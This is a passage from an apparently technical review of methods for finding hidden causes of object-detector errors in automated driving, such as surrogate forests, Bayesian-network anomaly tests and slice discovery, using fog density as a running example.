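The model was meant to be understandable to people, so that an engineer could trace a safety decision back to known factors. The forests achieved this only in part. They predicted the confidence score reliably only within certain constraints, and they predicted the errors in position and size reliably only when those errors were small.

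This is a serious limitation because large errors are usually more dangerous than small ones. A box that is off by a few centimetres hardly affects braking, but one that is off by two metres could make a pedestrian in the road appear to be on the pavement.

Part of the reason may be that forests average their data. If a leaf contains nine boxes that are off by 2 pixels and one that is off by 30, the tree predicts an error of 4.8 pixels for all ten. A feature missing from the list might explain the large error, in which case recording that feature would help. The data might also contain too few large errors to learn from, or the forest might have grouped the boxes badly. A poor prediction doesn't show which of these caused it.

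Missed objects are also hard to analyse because the detector produces no box for them, so an analyst has no position or size to check. If a team leaves these objects out of the surrogate's training data, it can exclude the ones that would have shown the effect of dense fog. The team can avoid this by training the surrogate to predict whether the detector finds each labelled object.

### How the 2023 study arrived at fog density

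In the 2023 study, Kurzidem and colleagues examined what an unexplained error in a surrogate means. They distinguished insufficiencies that could lie in the input features, the data or the machine learning model. They presented the work at a workshop in Macau in August 2023, and CEUR Workshop Proceedings published the workshop's papers that October as *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Safe Reinforcement Learning 2023*.

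They trained their surrogate, again a random forest, on what they call an introspective data set, optimised for reliable safety estimates. They extended the forest with boosting, in which each new tree learns to correct the errors of the trees before it, and with multi-output regression, in which one model predicts several quantities together. A multi-output tree can use the same leaves for all of these quantities, so an analyst can see whether a group of objects with poor confidence scores also has badly placed boxes.

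Kurzidem and colleagues then examined clusters of data in the model one at a time instead of relying on its overall score. As evidence, they used the model's performance, pictures of its decision trees, the distribution of the data and the correlations between input features.

The study found that homogeneous clusters, whose members resemble one another, can reveal technical limitations. It assigned each limitation to an equivalence class, a term from ISO/TR 4804, a technical report on the safety of automated driving. In software testing, an equivalence class is a set of inputs that should all produce the same kind of behaviour, so a few tests can stand for the whole set. For example, a detector might miss 90% of distant, mostly hidden pedestrians on every drive. The recorded features explain this poor result, and the team knows where the limit is.

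Unknown unknowns needed more work. Kurzidem and colleagues concluded that analysts must examine each of the three levels separately and narrow down the cause by elimination. In their case study, this led them to fog density, an input feature the surrogate lacked.

The far objects in the earlier example show how such an elimination could work. Suppose a tree puts all distant, unhidden pedestrians in one leaf. The detector misses 22% of them on average, but this average combines 8% on most drives with 80% on a few. A team could check the possible causes as follows:

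| Possible cause | What the team could do | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The data | Check the labels and add more drives with the same recorded features | The labels are correct, and the two groups of drives remain |
| The surrogate | Try deeper trees, boosting and a different type of model, and test them on new drives | Every model fails on the same drives |
| A recorded feature that the team has overlooked | Compare all recorded features between the good and bad drives | None of them separates the two groups |

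If neither the data nor the model explains the errors, the most likely cause is a missing input feature. An analyst therefore has to rule out both before concluding that a feature is missing, even though the input level comes first on the Fraunhofer list.

Checking the data includes checking whether apparent errors are labelling mistakes. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* gives an example from KITTI in which a detection counted as wrong might have been a real object that nobody had labelled. A group of drives with careless labels could look like a group with an unknown hazard.

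Part of the input space can also have too little data. Burton (2022), who co-authored both surrogate studies, had already named a lack of suitable training data and unforeseen changes in the environment as causes of errors in a trained model.

The surrogate lacked fog density, but an ODD in use, the detector's training images or even the available labels may have included it. The abstract omits the detector's name, whether the images were real or simulated, and the surrogate's scores with and without fog density. The study is good evidence that elimination can lead analysts to a plausible missing feature, but it doesn't show how often the method finds the right one.

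### Real and simulated images

An argument by elimination is much stronger when the images are simulated, because a simulator has a finite number of settings and its software can record all of them. An analyst who has ruled out every setting except fog density has a strong case that density is the missing feature, and can check this by running the surrogate again with density included.

On a real road, nobody has a complete list of what varies. A drive with many missed detections might differ from the others in fog, the age of the windscreen wipers, the coats pedestrians were wearing and many other ways, so ruling out some of these differences still leaves others that could explain the misses. If no instrument measured visibility, the analyst also has to estimate it from the images or lidar data before adding it to the surrogate, and an error in that estimate can hide part of visibility's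 effect.

Simulated images can also make a surrogate look better than it would be in practice. When simulated fog has the same density everywhere, a single number, such as visibility, describes it completely. Real fog is often patchy, so even a surrogate that includes visibility would leave some of the errors unexplained.

### When the surrogate is at fault

A surrogate that is too simple can produce the same kind of unexplained errors as a missing feature. Suppose a detector misses 40% of pedestrians who are both far away and partly hidden, and 2% of all others. A decision tree that splits only once, on distance, would predict the same miss rate for all distant pedestrians.

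On a drive through a city centre, 80% of distant pedestrians might be partly hidden, compared with 20% in a suburb. With 50 distant pedestrians on each drive, the detector would miss about 16 in the city and 5 in the suburb, but the tree would predict the same number for both. An analyst might wrongly conclude that some unrecorded property of city centres, perhaps the shop signs, causes the extra misses, when the cause is occlusion, which was already on the list. Allowing the tree a second split would solve the problem.

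A more flexible surrogate is therefore an obvious check, but it can overfit. A tree with enough questions can put almost every training object in its own leaf and so appear to explain even the misses that happened by chance. If images from the same foggy drive are in both the training and the test data, the tree may also identify the drive by its combination of street width, sun height and traffic. It would then predict the misses well without any information about fog. To prevent this, the team should keep all images from a drive in the same set, so that the surrogate is tested only on drives that were not in its training data.

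Another check doesn't need a surrogate. The team can select objects whose recorded features are nearly identical, such as unhidden pedestrians between 45 and 50 m away at midday, and compare their miss rates from drive to drive. If the rates differ by much more than chance would explain, the structure of a decision tree can't be the cause. However, few objects match this closely when the list of features is long.

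### From unexplained errors to a name

These calculations produce a set of drives on which the detector did worse than expected, but they don't identify fog density as the missing feature. Somebody has to look at the images, notice that they are hazy and propose fog as the cause.

A plausible name for the missing feature can still be wrong or too vague. Suppose the team adds a yes-or-no fog label to the surrogate, and that the 45% miss rate in fog is an average of 20% in thin fog and 70% in dense fog, with equal numbers of drives in each. The label explains the difference between clear and foggy drives, but the variance of the misses among foggy drives would still be about 640, compared with 25 if those drives all had the same miss rate. The team could then see that the surrogate still lacked something about the fog, such as its density.

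The team might also find a false explanation if it tries enough candidate labels. If it tests 50 irrelevant labels and accepts any whose link with the errors is strong enough to arise by chance only 5% of the time, it should expect to accept two or three. A label proposed after looking at one set of drives therefore needs testing on another. Tests based on a Bayesian network, a model of which conditions influence which, can make the search for a missing feature more systematic. Paired tests that change only the suspected feature can confirm its effect.

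### Testing a list of candidates

Analysts guessing at a missing feature can draw on studies that test many known ones. *Performance Limiting Factors of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Bayzidi, Smajic and colleagues, 2022) examines 21 factors that might cause a detector to miss pedestrians. Seventeen came from earlier research and four were new, including how crowded a pedestrian's surroundings are and how clearly the person's outline stands out from the background.

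They trained six detectors on more than 200,000 simulated images from the German research project KI Absicherung, and five of the six also on CityPersons, a set of about 3,500 real street images. They compared the value of each factor that applied to individual pedestrians with recall, the share of pedestrians the detector found.

A detector may do badly in some condition only because it saw few examples of that condition in training. Bayzidi and colleagues therefore required more than a link with recall before calling a factor "performance limiting". They also compared recall with how often each value of the factor occurred in the data, and looked for factors whose effect didn't follow this frequency. This resembles the Fraunhofer distinction between a problem with an input feature and a problem with the data.

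Nine factors passed:

- occlusion
- distance
- the pedestrian's height in the image
- crowding
- the strength of edges in the whole image
- the strength of edges in the background
- the strength of edges along the pedestrian's outline
- fog intensity
- the wetness of the road

Occlusion had the greatest effect. The ranking supports the usual choice of distance and occlusion as inputs to a surrogate, but it also suggests that those two alone would leave some errors unexplained.

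Contrast didn't pass, which is surprising because fog hides objects by lowering it. Bayzidi and colleagues measured contrast as the variation in brightness inside the pedestrian's box. A plain coat would score low even in clear air, which may be why this measure poorly predicted whether the detector found the person. An analyst who used it in place of fog density in a surrogate could easily conclude that fog hardly mattered.

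The study has weaknesses as a guide to fog. It had fog intensity only for the simulated images because, as Bayzidi and colleagues note, this is hard to measure in real ones. They also left out pedestrians more than 50 m away to make factors other than distance easier to study. At 50 m, fog with a visibility of 300 m still leaves 61% of the contrast, so this cut-off removed the pedestrians whom thin fog would affect most.

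Their method also considers factors one at a time. They point out that a single image can combine several factors, so nobody can tell from it which one caused a miss, and they therefore looked for patterns across the whole data set. But those patterns don't separate factors that tend to occur together. If the foggy images in a data set also have wetter roads, both fog and wet roads will appear to lower recall. A forest that includes both factors can compare foggy images with dry roads and foggy images with wet ones, if the data contain enough of each.

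Bayzidi and colleagues set no numerical threshold and relied partly on judgement. They accepted the strength of edges along the outline despite its low correlation coefficient because the graph showed a clear relationship. This can be reasonable, since a correlation coefficient may miss a curved relationship, but another team could draw up a slightly different list from the same graphs.

The biggest difference from the Fraunhofer approach is what each can discover. Bayzidi and colleagues could find that fog intensity mattered because somebody had already recorded it for every simulated image. The same analysis couldn't have found this on CityPersons, which has no fog intensity values. A team can at least learn from a surrogate's unexplained errors that its list of features is too short.

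Their definition of a limiting factor also depends on how the detector was trained. In FogDrive, a detector trained on clear images lost a third of its score at a visibility of 100 m, but one trained on fog of that density lost nothing. An analyst studying only the clear-trained detector couldn't tell whether fog had removed information from the images or the detector had never learned to use the information that remained. Adding foggy images to the training set could fix a lack of training, but missing information calls for a lower speed, another sensor or a stricter ODD.

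## How do statistical tests on a causal model find missing conditions?

Adee and colleagues, most of them at Bosch, first presented a more systematic search for missing conditions in 2021. Experts draw a diagram of what they think causes a detector's errors, and a statistical test picks out the recorded scenes that the diagram explains poorly. The experts then look only at those scenes and try to name what is missing. The team tried this on a lidar detector, not a camera, and found that traffic density was missing from the diagram.

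### Drawing the network

The diagram is a Bayesian network. Each node is a variable, such as how much of a car is hidden or whether the detector missed it. An arrow runs from a node to each node it influences, and the node at the start of an arrow is a parent of the one at its end. Every node has a table with the probability of each of its values for every combination of its parents' values. Multiplying the matching table entries gives the probability of a complete description of an object and its surroundings:

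P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

Software can learn the arrows from data, but Adee and colleagues prefer to have experts draw them. The number of possible networks grows very fast with the number of nodes, and seven nodes already allow more than a billion. Software can connect only labelled variables, whereas a person looking at a scene may notice a condition that has no label.

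The probabilities in the tables come from counting:

θ = M[u, x] / M[u]

M[u] is the number of training objects whose parent variables have the values u, and M[u, x] is the number of those objects with the outcome x. The invented example below has a single arrow, from a pedestrian's distance to whether a camera detector misses the pedestrian.

| Distance | Training pedestrians | Missed | θ for a miss |
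|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 400 | 20 | 5% |
| Medium | 480 | 30 | 6.25% |
| Far | 119 | 50 | 42% |

### How rare is one miss?

Suppose the detector misses a pedestrian at medium distance in a new recording. The network gives this outcome a probability of 6.25%. To judge how unusual that is, the team compares it with the probabilities of the outcomes for the 999 training pedestrians. Only the 20 misses at near distance were less likely, and the 30 misses at medium distance were equally likely.

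A p-value is the probability of a result at least as rare as the one observed. Ties make it ambiguous, so the method uses a range:

- lower end = less likely outcomes / (training objects + 1) = 20/1,000 = 0.020
- upper end = (less likely + equally likely outcomes + 1) / (training objects + 1) = 51/1,000 = 0.051

The team then chooses a significance level α, here 0.05, and calculates the fraction of the range below it. This fraction is (0.05 − 0.020) / (0.051 − 0.020) = 0.97, so this miss counts as 0.97 of a significant case. A near miss has a range of 0 to 0.021, all below α, so it counts as a whole case. Detected pedestrians count as zero.

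McFowland, Speakman and Neill (2013) introduced the ranges in *Fast Generalized Subset Scan for Anomalous Pattern Detection*, which aimed to find suspicious groups of records, such as container shipments used for smuggling. They point out that counting every tie as rarer would make results look too ordinary. If a variable carries no information, all its values tie, every range runs from 0 to 1, and each record counts as 0.05 of a case, which is exactly the share expected by chance.

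### From rare results to a suspicious scene

Adee and colleagues add up the significant cases in each scene because objects in the same scene share its conditions, and an omitted feature leaves extra variation in the errors only when several objects share it. A scene with N objects should contain about αN significant cases by chance, and the method flags any scene with more. In a scene of ten pedestrians at medium distance, three misses add up to 2.9 cases, compared with the 0.5 expected by chance, so the method flags the scene for the experts to review.

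This is a low bar. A single miss among the ten would also exceed 0.5, and with a miss rate of 6.25% that would happen in 48% of such scenes. McFowland and colleagues instead measure how far a group exceeds the expected number. One of their scores is:

score = (significant cases − αN) / √(Nα(1 − α))

The scene with three misses scores 3.5 and the scene with one scores 0.7, so a team could send the experts the highest-scoring scenes first.

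The experts either attribute a flagged scene to chance or name a condition that might explain it. If they name a condition, the team labels it throughout the data, adds it to the network, recalculates the tables and runs the test again. A fall in the number of flagged scenes supports the new condition, but the experts make the final decision.

### The lidar case study

The test car carried four lidars on the corners of its roof, and a neural network used their data to detect other cars. The team considered cars up to 140 m away along one axis and 50 m along the other. Most recordings came from European motorways. The paper reports about 20,000 labelled objects, but its separate counts for motorways and towns add up to 200,508.

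The starting network came from *Systematic Modeling Approach for Environmental Perception Limitations in Automated Driving* (Adee and Gansch, 2023) and has seven nodes. Weather influences the state of the road and the light, and these influence reflections. Whether a car is missed depends directly on reflections, occlusion and truncation (the car being partly outside the sensor's field of view).

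Adee and colleagues randomly split the data several times into 80% for training and 20% for testing. On average, the statistical test flagged 3.68% of the test scenes. The experts examined the runs with the most flagged scenes. They found a possible explanation for 33 of the 62 scenes with unusual misses. They could also suggest a new condition for 65 of the 121 scenes with unusual occlusion and 13 of the 23 with unusual reflections.

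For the misses, the experts most often named traffic density and vehicle size (20 scenes each). They also named lane division (13), vehicle activity, such as parked or moving (11), and driving context, meaning motorway or town (7). Five scenes showed cars loaded on a trailer. In eight scenes the experts suspected a labelling error, so the test can expose bad data as well as missing conditions. The suggestions add up to 90 for 33 scenes, so the experts often had several candidates for the same scene and could not choose between them by eye.

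The team then tested three candidates that came up fairly often and already had labels. It also tried removing truncation from the network.

| Change to the network | Node tested | Change in flagged scenes | Experts' decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add traffic density | Misses | −24.5% | Accepted |
| Add traffic density | Occlusion | −49.5% | Accepted |
| Add traffic density | Reflection | +7.8% | Rejected |
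| Add driving context | Misses | −4.2% | Inconclusive |
| Add vehicle activity | Misses | +29.0% | Rejected |
| Remove truncation | Misses | +0.5% | Inconclusive |

If the 24.5% fall applied to the 62 scenes with unusual misses, about 47 would remain, so traffic density leaves most of them unexplained.

The result for driving context is the most instructive for fog. Only 863 of the 200,508 objects (0.4%) came from towns, so even a large effect of town driving could hardly have changed the total. Fog is often just as rare in driving data, so a team that added fog to a network might also get an inconclusive result.

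### Direct cause or common cause?

A new condition can affect misses directly, or it can affect both the misses and another node that influences them. In the second case it is a common cause, or confounder, and leaving it out distorts the other node's apparent effect.

*Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (Gansch, Putze et al., 2025) gives an invented example in which weather affects both how bright objects are and how often a camera misses them. Making every object bright without changing the weather would raise the miss rate from 5.5% to about 5.9%. The camera misses only 4.8% of the objects that are already bright, but these mostly appear in sunshine, when the camera detects objects better anyway. An engineer who relied on the 4.8% figure and brightened all the images would make the detector worse.

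Testing misses alone can't show whether the new condition also influences occlusion, because the table for misses is the same either way. Adee and colleagues therefore test each node separately. Adding traffic density reduced the number of flagged scenes for both misses and occlusion, so the final network has an arrow from traffic density to each. It has no arrow to reflection, where the number of flagged scenes rose.

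In *Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies* (Adee, 2023), a doctoral thesis on the same data, correcting for traffic density raised the miss rate for mostly hidden cars in one area, 50 to 72 m from the vehicle, from 79% to 95%. A team that accepted miss rates up to 80% would have wrongly accepted the uncorrected figure.

These tests don't show which way an arrow should point, because two linked variables each help to predict the other, so the experts supply the direction. Adee and colleagues admit that a third variable, still missing from the model, could explain the effect of traffic density. Fog could be that variable if it slowed the traffic into a queue and also weakened the lidar's signal. The queue would then appear to cause the misses.

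### What would change for a camera in fog

The statistics require only a list of recorded conditions and a record of which objects the detector missed, so they also work for a camera. The network would have to change, because weather in the Bosch network can affect misses only through reflections, while fog hides an object from a camera by lowering its contrast. A camera network would need arrows directly from visibility and distance to misses.

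The lidar study provides no evidence about fog. According to Adee, its weather label could be "cloudy", "sunny", "rainy", "clear" or "not defined", so a foggy scene would have received one of these labels.

Camera images make one part of the experts' task easier, because haze is obvious in a photograph but hard to recognise in a lidar point cloud. The experts would still have to convert "hazy" into a visibility in metres, or at least into visibility bands.

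Adding bands requires more data. In the Bosch network, the parents of a miss have 16 combinations of values. Four visibility bands would make 64, and adding four distance bands would make 256, many with only a handful of objects. Adee uses plain counts, so if a combination has four training objects and the detector found them all, the estimated probability of a miss is zero. McFowland and colleagues avoid this by adding a small amount to every count, which would make the probability 0.5/5, or 10%.

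Fog also exposes a weakness in how the test ranks outcomes. Fog hides distant pedestrians first, but the network already predicts that the detector will miss many of them. In the invented example, a far miss has a p-value range of 0.050 to 0.101 and counts as zero. If the detector missed all ten far pedestrians in a foggy scene, the total would be zero and the method would not flag the scene, even though ten such misses would happen by chance in only about one in 6,000 scenes. Comparing the number of misses in each scene with the number expected would reveal the problem.

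### Where the test can mislead

The number of flagged scenes is a doubtful measure of whether a network has improved. Because the p-values are based on ranks, about 5% of test objects will count as significant whenever training and test objects come from the same pool, however many conditions the network omits. In the pedestrian example, the 20 near misses and 30 medium misses add up to 49 cases among 999 training pedestrians. Adding a condition changes which results are rare and which scenes they occur in, but hardly changes the number flagged.

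Suppose there are 100 scenes of ten objects each, with 50 significant cases in total. The method flags ten scenes if fog concentrates the cases in ten, but about 40 if the cases are scattered at random. A network that fully accounted for fog could therefore produce more flagged scenes than one that left it out.

Adee and colleagues assume that scenes of the rare kind occur in the test data but not in the training data, and concede that this may not hold. They split the data at random, which makes the assumption unlikely to hold. The 24.5% fall is therefore weaker evidence that traffic density is a missing condition than it appears. The thesis offers some separate support, because the detector missed considerably more cars in dense traffic than in light traffic, except close to the vehicle. A team could do better by testing on whole drives from new places or seasons and checking whether the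 extended network gives a higher probability to what happened on those drives.

Running many tests creates false alarms too. To correct for this, McFowland and colleagues generate artificial data sets in which nothing is wrong and record the highest score in each. If the highest score in 9 of 999 artificial sets exceeds the highest score in the real data, the corrected p-value for the real score is (9 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 1%. Adee and colleagues don't describe such a correction and rely on the experts to dismiss chance occurrences.

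The study's two experts found no explanation for 29 of the 62 scenes with unusual misses. Adee and colleagues note that these scenes may still contain a missing condition. The study also left some explanations untested, such as the cars on trailers, because no labels existed for them. Fog density would usually go untested for the same reason.

Adee states that the method assumes a new condition has left traces in the recordings. A team that has never driven in dense fog will get no foggy scenes to examine, so expertise won't help it find that condition.

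### Checking the arrows and looking for hidden causes

Gansch and colleagues continued the Bosch work in 2025. Their example network includes traffic density from the start, with arrows to occlusion and to one of two sensors. They still have experts draw the arrows, use invented data, and leave learning the arrows from real data to future work. Other researchers have developed ways to test whether an expert's network is wrong.

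One test checks what a network's absent arrows imply. The Bosch network, for example, implies that weather provides no further information about misses once reflection, occlusion and truncation are known. If rain still predicts misses among cars that match on those three, an arrow or a node is missing. *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test* (Eulig, Mastakouri and colleagues, 2023) counts how many such predictions fail. Since some will fail by chance, the test shuffles the names of the nodes and counts again. Seven nodes allow 5,040 arrangements, and the expert's network passes only if few of them produce as few failed predictions as it does.

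Eulig and colleagues found that doing better than random was "a surprisingly high bar" for both experts and algorithms, and they list unidentified common causes among the reasons. But a failed test doesn't identify what is missing, and a network can pass even if it lacks an important condition.

A newer test, described in *Falsifying Causal Graphs With Outlier Events* (Orchard, Faller and Janzing, 2026), can work with one unusual event. It relies on the principle that weak outliers rarely cause strong ones. Suppose a drive has an ordinary level of reflections, exceeded on half of all drives, but a miss rate that only one drive in 1,000 reaches. If reflections were the only cause of misses, a jump this large would typically have a probability of at most 0.001/0.5, or 0.2%, so the analyst would have good reason to doubt the causal model.

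This could suit fog, since a team may have only one foggy drive. However, the analyst has to know where the disturbance began, or at least limit the number of places where it could have begun. Orchard and colleagues also warn against testing on an event chosen because it was unusual, which rules out simply using a flagged scene. Their tests assume continuous measurements, but the Bosch nodes are categories. The simpler version used in this example also requires at most one route between any two nodes, and the Bosch network has two from weather to reflection.

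Causal discovery algorithms go further and infer the model's arrows from the data. Most assume that every common cause is in the data, but Fast Causal Inference (FCI), an algorithm from the 1990s, allows for hidden ones. Suppose a fleet's cameras and lidars tend to miss more objects on the same drives. Scratches on the camera lens increase the camera's misses but are unrelated to the lidar's, and scratches on the lidar's cover affect only the lidar.

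If the camera's misses caused the lidar's, scratched camera lenses would coincide with more lidar misses, and they don't. The same argument rules out the opposite direction. FCI would therefore draw a two-headed arrow between the two kinds of miss, which stands for a hidden common cause. That cause could be fog, spray or heavy traffic, so someone still has to review the drives to identify it.

FCI depends on many statistical tests of whether variables are related, and Eulig and colleagues show that such tests can give far more false alarms than intended when they control for several other variables. FCI also can detect a hidden condition only if it affects at least two recorded variables. If a team's only sensor is a camera, and fog affects nothing else the team records, FCI will produce the same network with or without fog.

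## Can software find weak groups of images that nobody has labelled?

Adee and colleagues start from a diagram of known conditions and look for scenes that it explains poorly. Slice discovery software instead starts from the images and searches for slices on which a neural network does much worse than average. A slice is a subset of the data that shares a property, such as all images taken in fog at night.

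A useful slice has a high error rate and is coherent, which means that a person can describe what its images have in common. A high error rate isn't enough because a group of all the images the network got wrong would have an error rate of 100%, but those images might have nothing else in common.

Some methods group images that a neural network represents similarly, and a person then names each group. These methods can find a condition that nobody thought of, but the name may be wrong. Others search through combinations of listed attributes, so every result comes with a description, but they can't find an attribute that is missing from the list.

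### Grouping similar images

A neural network converts an image into a long list of numbers before it produces an output, and similar images tend to get similar numbers. d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, treat these numbers as coordinates, so that each image becomes a point. Their software then looks for the region where the network's outputs are worst on average. It gives each image a weight:

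weight = max(1 − τ × (distance from the centre of the region)², 0)

A larger τ makes the region, or "spotlight", narrower. Without a limit, the spotlight could shrink to the single worst image, so the weights must add up to at least a minimum share of the data set. d'Eon and colleagues set this minimum at 2% for images, because much smaller spotlights showed no common theme and much larger ones included too much.

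D'Eon and colleagues tried the spotlight method on a network that guesses people's gender from photographs. The first five spotlights contained faces in profile, young children, shadowed or partly hidden faces, Black faces in poor light, and Asian faces. The software had no labels for age, race or camera angle. It produced no descriptions, so the researchers had to work out the themes by looking at the pictures.

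*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) automated the naming of weak groups. Its method, DOMINO, uses CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. CLIP gives images and text comparable coordinates, so a photograph of a dog ends up close to the words "a photo of a dog". DOMINO groups images by their CLIP coordinates, their correct labels and the network's outputs, so the images in a group tend to look alike and have the same kind of error.

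DOMINO names a group by subtracting the average coordinates of the object class from those of the group. For foggy images of pedestrians, removing the average pedestrian should leave something close to "fog". DOMINO then picks the best match from a prepared list of phrases, so it can't name the group "fog" if the list doesn't include that word.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested DOMINO in 1,235 cases with known weak slices, using photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. It found 36% of the slices. When the slice was a rare kind of photograph, DOMINO ranked the correct name or a synonym first in 35% of cases and among its top ten in 57%.

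### How often the groups are real

*Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) tests methods for finding groups of images that a network classifies poorly. The researchers planted weaknesses in networks by mislabelling certain kinds of training image, then measured how many each method found. Their own method, PlaneSpot, groups images on a two-dimensional map.

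| Method | Found in drawings of simple shapes | Found in everyday photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlight | 79% | 14% |
| DOMINO | 64% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 48% |

The results for photographs are much worse, even though Plumb and colleagues used a more lenient definition of "found" for them. The networks trained on photographs may have had natural weaknesses too, and the table does not count any of those that the methods found. All the methods found a smaller share of the weaknesses when a network had several, often because they merged two into one group. If a detector fails both in fog and at night, an engineer might therefore get one mixed group and call it "poor visibility".

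In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues studied how people interpret these groups. Fifteen computer science students looked at sets of 20 images and described where they thought a network did badly. Johnson and colleagues then ran the network on a sample of images that matched each description. They counted a description as correct if the network's accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower on those images than on images of the object in general.

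They found enough matching images to check 136 descriptions. The students were right 73% of the time with groups from DOMINO, 49% with groups from PlaneSpot and 35% with a random selection of the network's errors. Only DOMINO was significantly better than the random selection.

Three students saw each group. All three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the groups from DOMINO and PlaneSpot, and for 30% they gave three different ones. Descriptions that matched at least 15 of a group's 20 images were correct about as often (60%) as all descriptions of these groups (61%).

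This happens because the software selects images with errors. Suppose a detector finds 90% of pedestrians who carry umbrellas. A group containing only the missed 10% would look coherent, and an engineer might conclude that the detector fails on pedestrians with umbrellas. To avoid this mistake, the engineer has to test the detector on a fair sample of these pedestrians.

### Searching a list of attributes

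*Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025) starts from attributes that safety experts might include in an ODD. Few data sets have labels for all of these, so the method uses CLIP to add them. To label clothing, for example, CLIP compares a cropped image of a pedestrian with one text for bright clothes and one for dark clothes, and the software records the better match. The resulting table has a row for each pedestrian, listing the attributes and whether the network under test found the person.

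An existing algorithm called SliceLine then searches the table. It scores every attribute and every pair of attributes:

score = α × (slice error − average error) / average error − (1 − α) × (all objects − objects in slice) / objects in slice

The first term rewards a high error rate and the second penalises small slices. Gannamaneni and colleagues set α to 0.95. Suppose a detector misses 10% of all pedestrians but 40% of those who are partly hidden and wear dark clothes, and this slice contains 5% of the pedestrians. The slice's score is 0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 19 = 1.9. They also required a slice to contain at least 1% of the data and, in most experiments, to have at least 1.5 times the average error.

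### Correcting for wrong labels

CLIP mislabels some images, which mixes good and bad cases and makes a weak slice look less weak than it is. Gannamaneni and colleagues correct for this by checking a sample of the labels by hand.

Suppose a team adds fog to the list. The detector misses 30% of the pedestrians labelled "foggy" and 10% of the rest. The hand check shows that 70% of the "foggy" labels and 90% of the other labels are right. If F is the true miss rate in fog and N is the true miss rate elsewhere, then:

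0.7F + 0.3N = 30%

0.1F + 0.9N = 10%

Solving for F gives the correction:

F = (30% × 0.9 − 10% × 0.3) / (0.7 + 0.9 − 1) = 24% / 0.6 = 40%

The true miss rate in fog is therefore 40%, and N is about 7%. The denominator, 0.6 here, depends on how informative the labels are. It would be zero if pedestrians labelled "foggy" were no more likely to be in fog than the others, and the software discards slices where it is close to zero.

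The accuracy of the correction depends on the hand check, and Gannamaneni and colleagues checked only 60 labels for each attribute. If 42 of 60 "foggy" labels are right, the true share of correct labels could plausibly be from 58% to 80%. The corrected miss rate would be 48% at the low end of that range and 36% at the high end.

The equations also assume that the detector does equally badly on foggy images whether CLIP labelled them correctly or not. The full formula has extra terms for any difference, but Gannamaneni and colleagues leave them out because estimating them takes too much manual work.

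For fog this assumption is doubtful, because thin fog is harder for CLIP to recognise and also affects the detector less. Suppose CLIP recognises only dense fog, and the detector misses 39% of pedestrians in dense fog but only 10% in thin fog, the same as in clear air. The observed miss rates would still be 30% and 10%, and the correction would still give 40%. But if CLIP had labelled 1,000 of 10,000 pedestrians "foggy", 700 pedestrians would be in dense fog and 900 in thin fog, and the true miss rate for all fog would be 22.5%. The corrected 40% would be far too high for fog in general, though it would happen to be about right for dense fog.

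### What the corrected search found

Gannamaneni and colleagues first tried the method on simulated tables with 200,000 rows and nine yes-or-no attributes. The correction helped the search find many more of the truly weak slices when many labels were wrong, although it also flagged some that were not weak. It made almost no difference when most labels were right.

They then used 202,599 photographs of celebrities that already had reliable labels, so they could compare the corrected figures with the true ones. The network under test was supposed to recognise a person in each picture, but it often classified people wearing hats as an "artifact" instead. For women in hats, the error rate was 38% with CLIP's labels, 61% after correction and 69% in reality. The top seven slices from the corrected search included the six with the highest true error rates. The corrected rate was too high for all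 seven except women in hats, in one case 69% when the true rate was 51%.

The correction also ruled out the slice that the uncorrected search had ranked worst, people with hats and pale skin, because CLIP's labels for pale skin were too unreliable to support that ranking.

Spotlight and DOMINO also found groups with high error rates in these photographs, but the groups were hard to interpret. One of DOMINO's descriptions of its worst group was "a photo of the vocalist person". A third clustering method, SVM FD, produced a clearer description, "a photo of a person wearing a hat". The comparison favours a search of listed attributes because Gannamaneni and colleagues judged every method against slices built from their own list, so a clustering method that had found an unlisted weakness would have scored badly.

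Their results on road images are less convincing. For a detector trained on BDD100K, the worst slice was partly hidden pedestrians in images labelled "not blurry". The detector missed 22% of them, compared with about 6% overall. All of the top five slices included "not blurry", which is odd, since sharp images should be easier. In the hand check, only 48% of the "not blurry" labels and 71% of the "blurry" ones were right. The correction therefore divides any observed difference between sharp and blurry images by 0.19, making it about five times as large. The pattern may well come from the labels rather than the detector.

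The list for road images covered age, gender, skin colour, clothing colour, blur and size, plus occlusion for BDD100K. It had no entry for weather, so the search could not have returned fog. Gannamaneni and colleagues acknowledge that an incomplete ODD limits their method, and suggest following it with root-cause analysis, such as counterfactual checks that change one property of an image at a time.

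They also cropped the images to single pedestrians and removed the smallest ones. Both steps make sense for labelling clothes but would make fog harder to study, because a crop of a nearby pedestrian shows little haze and the smallest pedestrians are often the distant ones that fog hides first. A team looking for fog would do better to have CLIP label the whole image.

### Letting a language model write the list

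A language model can propose many more attributes than a small team of experts. HiBug (2023) prompted one for attributes relevant to the task, then labelled the images with a model that handles both images and text. Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025), in *HiBug2*, found that such lists mostly covered the main object and included too little about its surroundings. Their system, first released as DebugAgent, prompts for attributes of the object, the background and the whole image, including lighting and noise. It also gives the model pairs of images from the data set and prompts it to list their differences, which could add fog to the attributes if one image in a pair is hazy.

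More attributes mean many more combinations. HiBug2 keeps the search manageable by dropping any slice with fewer than ten images, since adding another attribute can only make the slice smaller. Chen and colleagues report that their search was 510 times faster than a simple one.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, replace short tags with full descriptions, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". Their system, developed at Apple, works in three steps:

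1. A language model proposes descriptions of difficult cases, some from general knowledge and some from captions of images in the data set.
2. A vision-language model answers whether each object fits each description. The software uses the probability of "yes" compared with "no" as a score from 0 to 1.
3. Among objects that score above 0.5, the software checks whether errors become more common as the score rises. If they do, it keeps the description.

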